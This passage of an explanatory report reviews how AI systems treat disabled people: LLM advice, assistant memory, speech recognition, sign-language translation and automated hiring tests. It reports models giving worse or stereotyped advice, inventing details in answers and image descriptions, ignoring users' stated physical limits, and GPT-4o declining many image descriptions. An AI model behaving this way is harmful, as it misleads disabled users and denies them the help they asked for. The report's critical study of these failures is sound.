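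The researchers put the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored the answers in three ways. VADER, a program with a dictionary of positive and negative words, rated their tone. A classifier called Regard rated how favorably they presented people, which *AccessEval* treats as a sign of stereotyping. Another LLM graded them out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. An answer counted as worse if its score fell by at least 5%:

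score without disability − score with disability ≥ 0.05 × score without disability

| Measure | Share of answers that were worse, average of 21 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (VADER) | 55% | 50% | 62% |
| Stereotyping (Regard) | 55% | 47% | 61% |
| Errors and other faults (LLM grader) | 40% | 23% | 57% |

The average of 55% for tone and stereotyping is only modestly above what chance would produce. If mentioning a disability made no difference and scores varied randomly from one answer to the next, the second answer would still score lower than the first about half the time, and at least 5% lower slightly less often. The results varied by disability, with tone worse in 67% of answers about hearing impairments but only 44% of those about mental health.

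The drop in the LLM's grades is more convincing, although the percentage is lower. Two answers often get the same grade, so chance would produce fewer drops, and all 21 models had a lower average grade on the questions that mentioned disability. *AccessEval* doesn't give the average size of the drop, but in a check on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores fell by at least 5% in 58% of cases, by at least 10% in 30%, and by at least 20% in 12%. (The first figure is 45% in the main results, so all three are rough.) Since typical grades were around 8, a 10% drop is less than one point.

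One chatbot answer recommended captions and sign language interpreters for people with visual impairments, another suggested a screen reader to people with hearing impairments, and a third invented a credit card program for people with mental health conditions. The researchers then added a list of suitable technologies to the prompt for two models. Grades for questions about speech impairments mostly rose, in one case from 7.05 to 7.69, but grades for those about visual impairments fell in 8 of 12 comparisons.

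### Can software tell which answer is worse?

VADER, which scores sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), is unreliable on text that mentions disability. When Venkit and colleagues tested it on template sentences, most templates averaged −0.31 with clinical terms for disabilities, −0.18 with disability terms common on social media and 0.00 with terms for non-disabled people. An answer that keeps repeating the name of a disability could therefore score lower, however encouraging it is.

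The LLM grader agreed closely with human raters (a correlation of 0.84), but the raters followed the same instructions. Their agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, not that those criteria match what disabled people need. In the study of ableist comments by Phutane and colleagues, LLMs' ratings matched those of disabled people much less closely. What counts as an error is also debatable. *AccessEval* marks text-to-speech software as a misplaced suggestion for people with speech impairments, yet lists text-to-speech apps among the technologies that help them.

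An answer can also change without getting worse, so a falling score doesn't show whether the change was necessary or harmful. A wheelchair user asking about a cruise needs to know about cabin doors and about ports where passengers go ashore in small boats, so an answer identical to everyone else's would be bad. Another of the benchmark's questions is how to plan an emergency fund "as a person with speech impairments", for which the best answer is probably almost the same as for anyone else.

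*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) studied how LLMs' advice changes when users mention being autistic. People disagree about how it should change. The researchers gave six LLMs everyday dilemmas with two options, such as joining coworkers for drinks after a tiring day or going home. The dilemmas corresponded to 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or obsessive. The user mentioned being autistic in only some of the prompts.

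Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. On average, disclosure made the models about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% otherwise. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences.

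To test whether stereotypes explained the shift, Wohn and colleagues also ran prompts in which the user claimed the stereotypical trait directly, such as being introverted. If the models were treating autistic people as introverts, disclosing autism and claiming introversion should affect the same dilemmas most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.55 for Claude and the introvert stereotype, but each model's average across the stereotypes was between 0.01 and 0.33, so stereotypes account for only part of the change.

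Eleven autistic adults who saw examples of the advice disagreed about it. One was furious at advice not to ask someone out, while another thought it made some sense. One valued the caution because they didn't want to be pushed into burnout, and another complained, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants viewed the advice more favorably after reading the model's reasons for it. The advice may have been more sensible than it looked from the numbers alone, or the explanations may just have been persuasive. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still mention autism when asking for this kind of advice.

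### Cheerful lives and imagined feelings

Newer models write much happier stories than the 2023 chatbot did. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral-8x7B write social media posts in the voice of disabled people, including blind, deaf, autistic and depressed people. They compared these 1,080 posts with about 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit. VADER, a sentiment analysis tool, rated at least 96% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. VADER tends to give lower scores to text about disability, so its bias can't explain the models' high scores.

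A classifier trained to detect depression found signs of it in 47% of the Reddit posts and in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even when the model was told to write as a depressed person. The models used words such as "community", "journey" and "inclusion" more often than the Reddit users did, and the Reddit users wrote more about pain, jobs and money. A typical machine-written post moved from a challenge through personal growth to acceptance, while many of the real posts described exhaustion with no resolution.

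The comparison probably overstates how unrealistic the models are. People often post on Reddit because they have a problem, one of the six forums was about depression, and a request to introduce yourself invites a cheerful answer. Bombieri and colleagues also did not have disabled people rate the posts.

The models were almost as relentlessly positive when asked to write as "a person", with no disability mentioned, so unrealistic positivity seems to be a general tendency. Mentioning a disability made their writing slightly sadder and less joyful, and they wrote less about careers and entertainment. This is compatible with *AccessEval*, because a text can be gloomier than its non-disabled counterpart and still be too cheerful to be believable.

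Models that describe images can also add feelings that a picture doesn't show. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested 15 such models on 200 synthetic images of people. They asked for a plain description of each person, then for a description "considering they may have" a particular disability. In one example, a model described a person working in a calm, tidy office as "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentioned mental health disorders.

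Unsupported interpretations of this kind appeared in 94% of the descriptions from Gemma 3 4B but only 3% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because it fully or partially declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. Explicit stereotypes were less common, at about 10% or less for every model.

The prompt encourages speculation because it instructs the model to consider a disability that the image may not show. The LLM that judged the descriptions was given only the text, so it could have counted a real detail as invented. The audit also doesn't measure how accurately these models describe scenes to blind people. But it suggests a risk for a blind person who mentions a friend's depression while asking about the friend's photograph, because the blind person can't check whether the friend's expression is really "tense".

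### Everyday use

These controlled tests all used models from 2025 or earlier. So did *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), in which 13.9% of ordinary prompts drew harmful answers, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan. The most recent evidence about the assistants people actually use comes from interviews. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini regularly or had done so in the past.

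Participants described clear benefits. A blind participant has ChatGPT read out documents that don't work with a screen reader. A wheelchair user gets suggestions for accessible outings without repeating the request, because the assistant remembers that they use a wheelchair. Seven of the 12 welcomed this kind of memory. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. One of the six had seen rideshare drivers cancel after learning that the participant was blind.

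But five participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had told it about. One had discussed their muscular dystrophy with an assistant, which later told them to get up and take a walk when they mentioned feeling unwell. The same person said the assistant also brought up their needs too often. After learning that caregivers helped in the morning, it ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. *AccessEval* couldn't have detected either problem, because it tests one question at a time. The study had only twelve participants, many of them experienced with technology, so it can't show how common such failures are.

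Other evidence of benefits is also small in scale. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026), a researcher with chronic pain describes using AI features to reschedule events and finish emails during flare-ups. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people in which those who mainly used American Sign Language became more comfortable with LLMs, while some who mainly used English found the answers unnatural.

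People may also like advice that isn't good. Wohn and colleagues cite research by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred a chatbot to a human for advice about communication at work. Professionals who reviewed the chatbot's advice warned that it could be misleading or harmful and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view.

In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI than a person read them sensitive documents if the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would still prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. Not everyone can be this cautious. One blind interviewee who tells assistants as little as possible pointed out that they can turn to a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service, which many blind people can't.

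## How well do speech and sign language systems work for disabled people?

For people with motor impairments, voice control can be the easiest or only way to use a computer. But conditions such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease often affect speech as well as movement, so the software may fail to recognize the speech of the people who need it most. For deaf people, speech recognition can caption what others say, but it often fails on their own voices and cannot interpret signing. Some automated job interviews also use speech recognition, which is at issue in a complaint against the software company Intuit.

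### From sound to text

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main parts of a voice assistant. An acoustic model estimates which speech sounds a recording contains, and a language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. A decoder combines the two estimates to choose a transcript. If a word in a request for a timer could be "five" or "fine", the language model rates "five" as more likely. Meanwhile, an endpointer estimates whether the person has finished speaking, partly from the length of the silence. Many newer systems use a single neural network to turn sound into text.

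A person who stutters may repeat a sound ("p-p-pop"), stretch it ("mmmmmom") or block, meaning speech briefly stops. The endpointer may mistake a block for the end of a command and cut the person off. Repeated fragments aren't words, but the decoder may transcribe them as real words. In a test from *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), a speaker repeated the start of "bureaucratic" in "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", and the model wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self".

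Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by impaired muscle control. In an example from *EasyCall corpus* (2021), a person who can't pronounce "st" says something like "top" for "stop", so software may identify the sounds correctly and still get the word wrong. Deaf people's speech can differ from hearing people's in rhythm, articulation and intonation. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) attributes the high error rates in recognizing deaf people's speech partly to commercial systems trained mostly on speech from fluent, non-disabled people.

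Examples of disabled speech are very rare compared with the audio used to train speech recognition models. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used free model, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Until 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for standard tests had 22 hours from 16 people.

Some systems also invent words. Whisper can add text during silences and after a recording ends, according to *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025). *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper invented text when it failed to recognize the speech of people with dementia, and returned nothing when a person spoke too quietly. An invented sentence may be more harmful than a blank because a reader can't tell that anything went wrong.

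### Counting errors

Word error rate is the usual measure of accuracy:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct transcript is "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which has one substitution in five words, an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has one substitution ("to" for "do") and one deletion ("you"), an error rate of 40%. The second transcript is much easier to understand, even though its error rate is twice as high.

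Insertions can push the word error rate above 100%. One speaker in Toyin and colleagues' test stuttered on the last word of "I had therapy", and the model wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". That is one substitution and five insertions for a three-word sentence, an error rate of 200%. Many studies cap the rate at 100% so that a few bad transcripts don't dominate the average.

For stuttered speech, the error rate also depends on what counts as the correct transcript. Someone dictating an article probably wants the software to delete repetitions, while a speech therapist needs to see them. Toyin and colleagues scored 11 models against both the intended words and a transcript that included every repetition. The best model on the intended words had an error rate of 13.9%, which rose to 22.0% when repetitions were included. Another model had the lowest error rate with repetitions included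 (17.2%) but ranked fifth on the intended words (27.4%). Most research on stuttering scores systems against the intended words, often without stating this, which rewards systems for deleting repetitions.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) ranked 25 models on a larger collection. The table gives their results and those of Toyin and colleagues for intended words.

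| Speech | Sample | Word error rate, best to worst system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dysarthria | 2 speakers, 195 recordings | 0.9–7.6% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Moderate dysarthria | 2 speakers, 253 recordings | 17.7–31.6% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severe dysarthria | 4 speakers, 284 recordings | 51.8–68.8% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome | 437 speakers, 11,218 recordings | 13.4–49.6% | Moure and colleagues |
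| Stuttering | 3,430 recordings | 13.9–72.8% | Toyin and colleagues |

(ALS is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. The 49.6% came from a model that often described the recording instead of transcribing it.)

None of these studies scored non-disabled speakers on the same sentences. Alsayegh and Masood compare their results with the error rates below 5% that systems routinely reach on typical speech. By that standard, the best services handle mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech, but every service got more than half the words wrong for severe dysarthria. The samples are too small for reliable error rates at each level of severity. Among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average error rate across services was 49% for one and 78% for another. The study also left out recordings of one or two words, although people often control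 devices with short commands.

Older studies do have comparison groups. In *EasyCall corpus*, one system had a word error rate of 61.9% for dysarthric speakers and 6.6% for healthy speakers. *Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six systems on 1,373 recordings of people who stutter and on computer-generated fluent versions of the same sentences. The average error rate was 28.1% for the real recordings and 10.5% for the fluent versions. Whisper, the most accurate system, had error rates of 12.1% and 6.3%. A clean synthetic voice is probably easier to transcribe than a real interview, so stuttering may not account for the whole difference.

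Mujtaba and colleagues also added artificial stutters to audiobook recordings, which raised the average error rate from 7.1% to 29.5%. Stretched sounds caused the most errors, but they caused the fewest in Toyin and colleagues' test of real stuttering. The artificial versions lasted 5 to 25 times as long as the original sounds, which may explain the difference. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) used real speech from podcasts and found that Whisper did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, particularly when speakers repeated sounds.

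The evidence on Deaf speech is weaker. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which commercial systems had error rates above 70%, even for highly intelligible deaf speakers. Models have since become much better at recognizing other kinds of speech, so this figure may be out of date. The large new collections of disabled people's speech may not provide better evidence, because the largest recruits people with any of five conditions, which don't include deafness.

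### Fixing cut-offs

Small changes to existing software can fix some errors. In 2022, Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of these, 93% said friends always or usually understood them, and 67% said the same of strangers. But voice assistants often cut them off or misunderstood them.

Lea and colleagues collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. For people with a moderate or severe stutter, a voice assistant could cut off more than 20% of commands, and word error rates ranged from 13.6% to 49.2%. The researchers tuned the endpointer, which detects when someone has finished speaking, for stuttered speech. They also adjusted the decoder to favor common commands and removed repetitions from the transcript. These changes reduced cut-offs by 79% and lowered the average word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%.

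These changes have drawbacks. An endpointer that waits longer makes the assistant slower to respond, and removing repetitions makes the transcript less useful to a speech therapist. Mujtaba and colleagues point out that some people who stutter may also want a transcript to show how they actually speak.

### Adding disabled speech to the training data

Two large projects record disabled people's speech. Google's Project Euphonia had 1.2 million recordings by 2024 (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024, *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*). Participants did not consent to public release, so outside researchers can't use the recordings. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois shares its recordings with researchers who sign an agreement.

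Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added Euphonia recordings from 1,246 people to the training data of a Google model. The recordings made up only about 1% of the labeled speech. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, instead fine-tuned a public model from Nvidia, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller set of data. They used about 950 hours from the Speech Accessibility Project. Both teams tested people and sentences that were not in the training data:

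| Errors | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google model, words, before | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | – |
| Google model, words, after | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | – |
| Nvidia model, characters, before | 2.4% | 5.6% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| Nvidia model, characters, after | 1.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 30.6% |

The two models' figures are not comparable because character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, and because Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech rather than by a clinical rating.

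The Google model made about a third fewer errors at every level of severity, with no loss of accuracy on typical speech. This is strong evidence that a company can improve speech recognition for disabled users without making it worse for others. The Nvidia model improved most for the people whose speech it had transcribed least accurately, but it still got almost a third of their characters wrong. In the mildest group, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

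Competitions have produced similar gains. In the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 challenge, 22 teams submitted systems, and the best reduced the word error rate from 17.8% to 8.1%. The data came from 524 people, but about three-quarters of the test speech, by duration, was from people with Parkinson's disease. The 2026 challenge has a more even mix, with only 13 people with Parkinson's disease among 193 test speakers. Nguyen and colleagues reached a word error rate of 11.7% on the 2026 challenge's first test set, compared with 21.5% for the organizers' baseline. Their rate is higher than the best 2025 result, probably because the test data is harder.

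The new challenge is part of this year's competitions at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2026). It also rewards speed, and a system that takes several seconds to respond is of little use in conversation. Nguyen and colleagues' fastest live systems ran on ordinary processors with typical delays totaling about 0.9 seconds, and were almost as accurate as their slower systems.

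Test results can overstate accuracy if the test sentences also appear in the training data. For people new to the Nvidia model, the character error rate was 2.6% on sentences from its training data and 6.4% on new ones. This was partly because the familiar sentences were often short commands, but some difference remained after the researchers matched recordings by length. The final rankings in the 2025 challenge avoided this problem by using only new sentences.

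Telling a speech model about a speaker's condition helps much less than training it on more recordings. Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, a clinician's ratings of their speech. The transcripts changed little or got worse. In two models they checked more closely, a false diagnosis did no more harm than the correct one. Fine-tuning one of these models on recordings alone cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.

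### Personal models

Developers can also fine-tune a model on one person's voice. Tobin and colleagues compared this with adding other people's recordings:

| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Older, smaller Google model | 38.2% |
| Same model with other disabled people's speech added | 26.4% |
| Same model personalized for each speaker | 11.3% |
| Newer, larger Google model | 28.8% |
| Newer model with other disabled people's speech added | 17.5% |

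The personalized version of the older model was more accurate than the newer model with added data, so personalization can still be useful as general models improve. Newer methods may also require less work from the user. Moure and colleagues cite a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached an error rate of about 5% without retraining when given a few examples of the same person's speech.

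But recording even a few examples may be hard for someone who tires quickly, has difficulty reading or has a cognitive disability. A progressive disease such as ALS can also change a person's voice, making a personal model less accurate over time. Project Euphonia has released free personalization tools, but *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) notes that they are aimed at developers and rely on cloud services by default.

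Training a speech recognition model on a person's own recordings may help mainly with the phrases they recorded. Nguyen and colleagues studied the 30 speakers with the highest error rates among 300 whose voices were in the training data. The model got 5.8% of characters wrong in sentences these speakers had already recorded and 29.0% wrong in new ones. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers used the same model's errors to choose the speakers. Still, someone with severe dysarthria might be able to turn on the lights with a phrase they had recorded but not dictate a message. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system, and they recommend that such systems support human communication partners rather than replace them.

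### Sign language

Nearly 500,000 people in the United States communicate mainly in American Sign Language (ASL), according to *Assessment of Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users* (2024). ASL has its own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from those of English. It is also a different language from British Sign Language, although the United States and Britain share English as a spoken language. Signers use their faces and the space around them as well as their hands, so software that tracked only hand shape would miss some of the meaning. For example, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. A signer can also assign two people to different points in space, then move the sign for "give" from one point to the other to show who gave something to whom.

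Researchers usually measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a reference translation. On How2Sign, about 80 hours of ASL filmed in a studio, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4, according to *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026). Uni-Sign, a specialized system, scored 14.9. *Toward Real-Time Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports a score of 15.9 on a sample of the same data for a system designed for live use. Newer general chatbots have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and may do better.

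BLEU is a crude measure. If the reference is "She gave him the book", the correct translation "He got the book from her" would score 0 because the two sentences share no three-word sequence. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) argues for redefining the benchmarks. But paraphrasing can't explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 scored only 6.6 even when BLEU counted single words, compared with 40.2 for Uni-Sign.

Data from one sign language may help with another. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) describes a model that matched specialized systems on How2Sign without training on it, based on BLEURT scores, which measure similarity in meaning. But these tests only cover translation from signing into text. A conversation also requires translation into signing, and a signer at home or in a hospital may be harder to follow than one in a studio.

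### Who sets the agenda for sign language AI?

In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 recent papers and concluded that hearing researchers who don't sign dominate the field and choose its questions without enough Deaf leadership. They criticized the papers for focusing too heavily on what researchers perceived as Deaf people's communication barriers, using unrepresentative data and labels with no basis in linguistics, and building on flawed earlier models.

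Sign language systems learn from labeled examples. A common method labels each sign with an English word, which can leave out the raised eyebrows that make a sentence a question, so even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss part of the language.

The criticism of research that focuses on communication barriers is more open to dispute. A Deaf patient whose hospital has no interpreter faces a barrier, and translation software might help. But if researchers assume that Deaf people's main problem is being unable to talk to hearing people, they may neglect other uses. *Assessment of Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users*, for example, concerns Deaf people who want to operate a personal assistant, which need not involve a hearing person. Wang and colleagues also warn that poor translation software could displace human interpreters.

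Desai and colleagues want Deaf researchers to lead the field, not just advise it. Their review doesn't test whether Deaf-led teams build more accurate systems, though people who sign are better placed to notice when a data set or a translation is wrong. They also object that hearing people decide what Deaf people need, and higher accuracy wouldn't change that. *Deaf in AI* (2025) reports that calls for ethical development have improved some researchers' practices but that the biases remain. The writer describes often being the only disabled researcher in the room in large consortia on AI and disability.

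## Where does automated hiring screen out disabled applicants?

Applicants may face speech recognition, online forms, résumé filters, timed tests, games, personality questionnaires and recorded interviews before they speak to anyone at a company. Any of these can screen out disabled applicants by rejecting them over a requirement that their disability makes harder to meet.

Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, analyzed survey answers from 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. Of the 362, 42% had been through an automated test or interview for a job, and another 14% weren't sure. Disabled people were as likely as others to have taken one. But when asked about a particular test, 15% of disabled people reported trouble other than a lack of time, compared with 5% of non-disabled people. These percentages represent 21 and three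 people, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

### Online forms and résumé filters

A screen reader can describe a box or button on a form only if the page's code gives it a label. If the labels are missing, a blind applicant may hear "button" several times without learning which one submits the application. The American Foundation for the Blind reports that about one-third of participants in its Workplace Technology Study had difficulty accessing job applications and screening tests.

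Résumé filters can exclude disabled applicants because of their work history. A filter that favors continuous employment will rank an applicant who spent a year in cancer treatment below someone with the same skills and no gap, even though the software has no information about the cancer. A filter that counts only full-time experience would similarly disadvantage someone whose condition limited them to part-time work.

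Applicants who try to hide a disability may create a gap in their résumé. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, held focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people about automated hiring. Several said they would be more guarded about what they shared, although they knew that leaving out jobs or education that hinted at a disability would hurt their chances. For example, someone who leaves out two years at a disability charity may appear to have been unemployed during that time.

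Applicants usually see only the rejection, so they can say little about how a filter treated them. The evidence about this stage comes mainly from experiments on résumé-ranking models and from lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an applicant alleges that screening software rejected him for over 100 jobs.

### Timed tests and games

Some employers test applicants with simple computer games. In one, the player clicks to inflate a virtual balloon and tries to collect a reward before it bursts, which supposedly reveals how willing they are to take risks. In another, meant to test attention, pictures appear in rapid succession and the player indicates whether each points left or right. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), the vendor pymetrics takes between one and ten measurements from each of its games and uses them to estimate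 cognitive, social and emotional traits.

Disabled players' reaction times are hard to interpret. A slow click might mean that the player was undecided, but it might also mean that they have a tremor or needed time to find the target with a screen magnifier.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, tested such games with 17 disabled people for *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024). CDT asked them to take up to eight simulated hiring tests on two websites where applicants practice for the real ones. Eleven worked hourly jobs or were looking for them, and six were lawyers or law students. Many had more than one disability.

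| Test | Participants | Unable to finish | Results of those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game with moving equations | All 17 | 7 | 9 of 10 scored below the 5th percentile |
| Attention game with left and right arrows | 7 with vision disabilities | 6 | No score given |
| Judging what to do in 18 workplace situations | 7 with cognitive disabilities | 1 | 3 scored below the 10th percentile; the others were at the 22nd, 67th and 72nd |
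| Naming emotions from photographs | All 17 | 2 | Average accuracy of 31.2 out of 100 |

Only about one test taker in 20 should score below the fifth percentile, so nine out of ten is far too many to be chance. But the percentiles compare participants with the websites' other users, who may differ from typical applicants, and the participants had no job at stake. One became so overwhelmed that they "started guessing and clicking stuff". Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that employers use identical versions of the tests or determine how much weight they give the scores.

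The failures to finish the tests are easier to interpret. Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not parse the tests. One got through the balloon game by running text recognition on an image of the screen and then simulating mouse clicks, which the participant said required intermediate to advanced skill. Participants with cognitive disabilities had trouble with crowded screens and irrelevant details. A deaf participant whose main language is ASL would have liked signed instructions because English is their second language.

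A lawyer with a brain injury scored in the fourth percentile on one game. "I take depositions, I appear in court," the lawyer told the researchers. The lawyer's successful career is a good reason not to treat such a score as a measure of someone's ability to handle complex information, though one career can't show that the test is useless for every job.

Extra time is the usual accommodation for a timed test, but applicants may not get enough. One of the two websites allowed 25% more time, and the other offered no accommodations. In the earlier example of a 40-question test, 25% more time would let the blind applicant reach only question 25 instead of question 20.

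In Shock and Silverman's survey, 10% of disabled candidates and 5% of non-disabled ones ran out of time on the test they described. Only 17 people in total ran out of time, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was also unusually well educated (72% had at least a bachelor's degree), and people with less education may have different experiences.

### Tests of personality and emotion

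A personality test can screen out disabled people without mentioning disability, because some questions describe traits that doctors also use to diagnose autism or mental illness. The Daily Dot's *Aon is one of a growing number of companies using AI* reports that an autistic applicant told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) about a test with statements such as "I tend to avoid large groups of people" and "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". If an employer prefers outgoing people, an autistic applicant who answers honestly may lose points.

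In 2024 the ACLU complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive marketing, about the vendor Aon's claims that its products are "bias free" and "without adverse impact". According to Legal Dive, the ACLU alleges that Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, measures traits that overlap with characteristics close to the diagnostic criteria for autism and mental health disabilities. The ACLU also challenges gridChallenge, an Aon cognitive test, citing evidence that autistic people score lower on measures of working memory, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Law360 reports that the ACLU had already filed a charge with the EEOC on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. Neither agency appears to have announced an outcome.

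Overlap with the diagnostic criteria for autism is a good reason to suspect that a test screens out autistic applicants, but it doesn't show how many fail. Measuring that would require scores from autistic and non-autistic applicants for the same job. Some of the traits tested may also be relevant to particular jobs, though a night-shift programmer probably doesn't need to enjoy large groups.

On October 6, 2026, in its latest complaint, the ACLU asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a test called Emotify. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, and Criteria markets the result as a measure of emotional intelligence. The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions and may screen out qualified applicants with those conditions.

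The complaint makes two legal arguments. The first is that the test is likely to exclude autistic people unfairly. The second is that the test is so similar to a diagnostic one that it probably counts as a medical examination or a question about disability, which the ADA and California law prohibit before a conditional job offer. The second argument could succeed even if autistic applicants passed as often as everyone else, because it concerns what the test may reveal about them. The ACLU also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and test supervision.

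These are still allegations. Criteria does not appear to have responded publicly, and the department does not appear to have announced a decision. The ACLU's announcement includes no pass rates for autistic applicants.

Other evidence makes the concern plausible. Just Security reports that autistic people tend to score lower than others on tests of matching faces to emotions. An autistic participant in CDT's study explained that in real situations people can use social context to work out how someone feels, but a photograph provides none. An applicant could therefore do badly on the test but manage well with a customer whose complaint they have just heard. The study's average accuracy of 31.2 is weaker evidence, because the participants had various disabilities and Luria and colleagues give no comparable score for non-disabled people.

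### Recorded interviews

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera, usually with little time to prepare and a strict limit for each answer. Kameswaran and colleagues explain that the software may assess the applicant's words, voice, facial expressions and eye contact. A speech impairment could affect the voice score or cause errors in the transcript, and a blind person may not look at the camera. A time limit could cut off someone who stutters, even if nobody scores their voice.

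The interview in CDT's study used software that classified facial expressions. Fourteen participants recorded nine answers each. The software labeled 40% of the expressions neutral, 18% angry and 17% surprised. It labeled only one participant happy, in two answers, and labeled that person's other seven disgusted. One participant, whose face was disfigured by a shotgun blast, can't really smile or frown.

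Luria and colleagues point out that they have no figures for non-disabled people, who may also look neutral or angry while concentrating on a question. The labels therefore don't show that the software was worse for disabled people, but they do suggest that a label such as "disgust" is weak evidence of an applicant's attitude to the job.

Irrelevant details can change applicants' scores in other systems. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) describes an experiment by the German broadcaster BR with software that produced a personality profile from a one-minute video. A woman's score fell 10 points when she put on glasses and rose 20 when she wore a headscarf. BR did not test a hearing aid or a wheelchair, so their effect on the score is unknown.

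Nine of the 19 people in Kameswaran and colleagues' study had done an AI interview. One, who has dyslexia, found it very hard because there might be no chance to correct an answer. They had done well in a conventional interview where the employer sent the questions in advance, left five minutes between questions and allowed breaks. Another said eye contact is painful on some days, and that a human interviewer could ask about it. This person also relies on asking for clarification when they have brain fog, which a recorded interview doesn't allow.

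Participants also missed the chance to judge the employer. One woman with cerebral palsy, who walks with a limp, notices when an interviewer casually offers either the stairs or the elevator. Others mention their disability to see how the interviewer reacts. They can't learn from a recorded interview whether they could work comfortably at the company, so some may turn down a suitable job or accept one they can't keep.

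All 19 participants viewed AI interviews negatively, but ten had never done one. The researchers showed participants a marketing video and explained how software can turn expressions and voices into suitability scores, so many of the answers are reactions to a description. They also asked about automated disability detection, which Kameswaran and colleagues attribute to some platforms, though they acknowledge that it is unclear exactly how it works. None of the participants who had done AI interviews had succeeded in them, but little can be concluded from this without a comparison group, since most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful.

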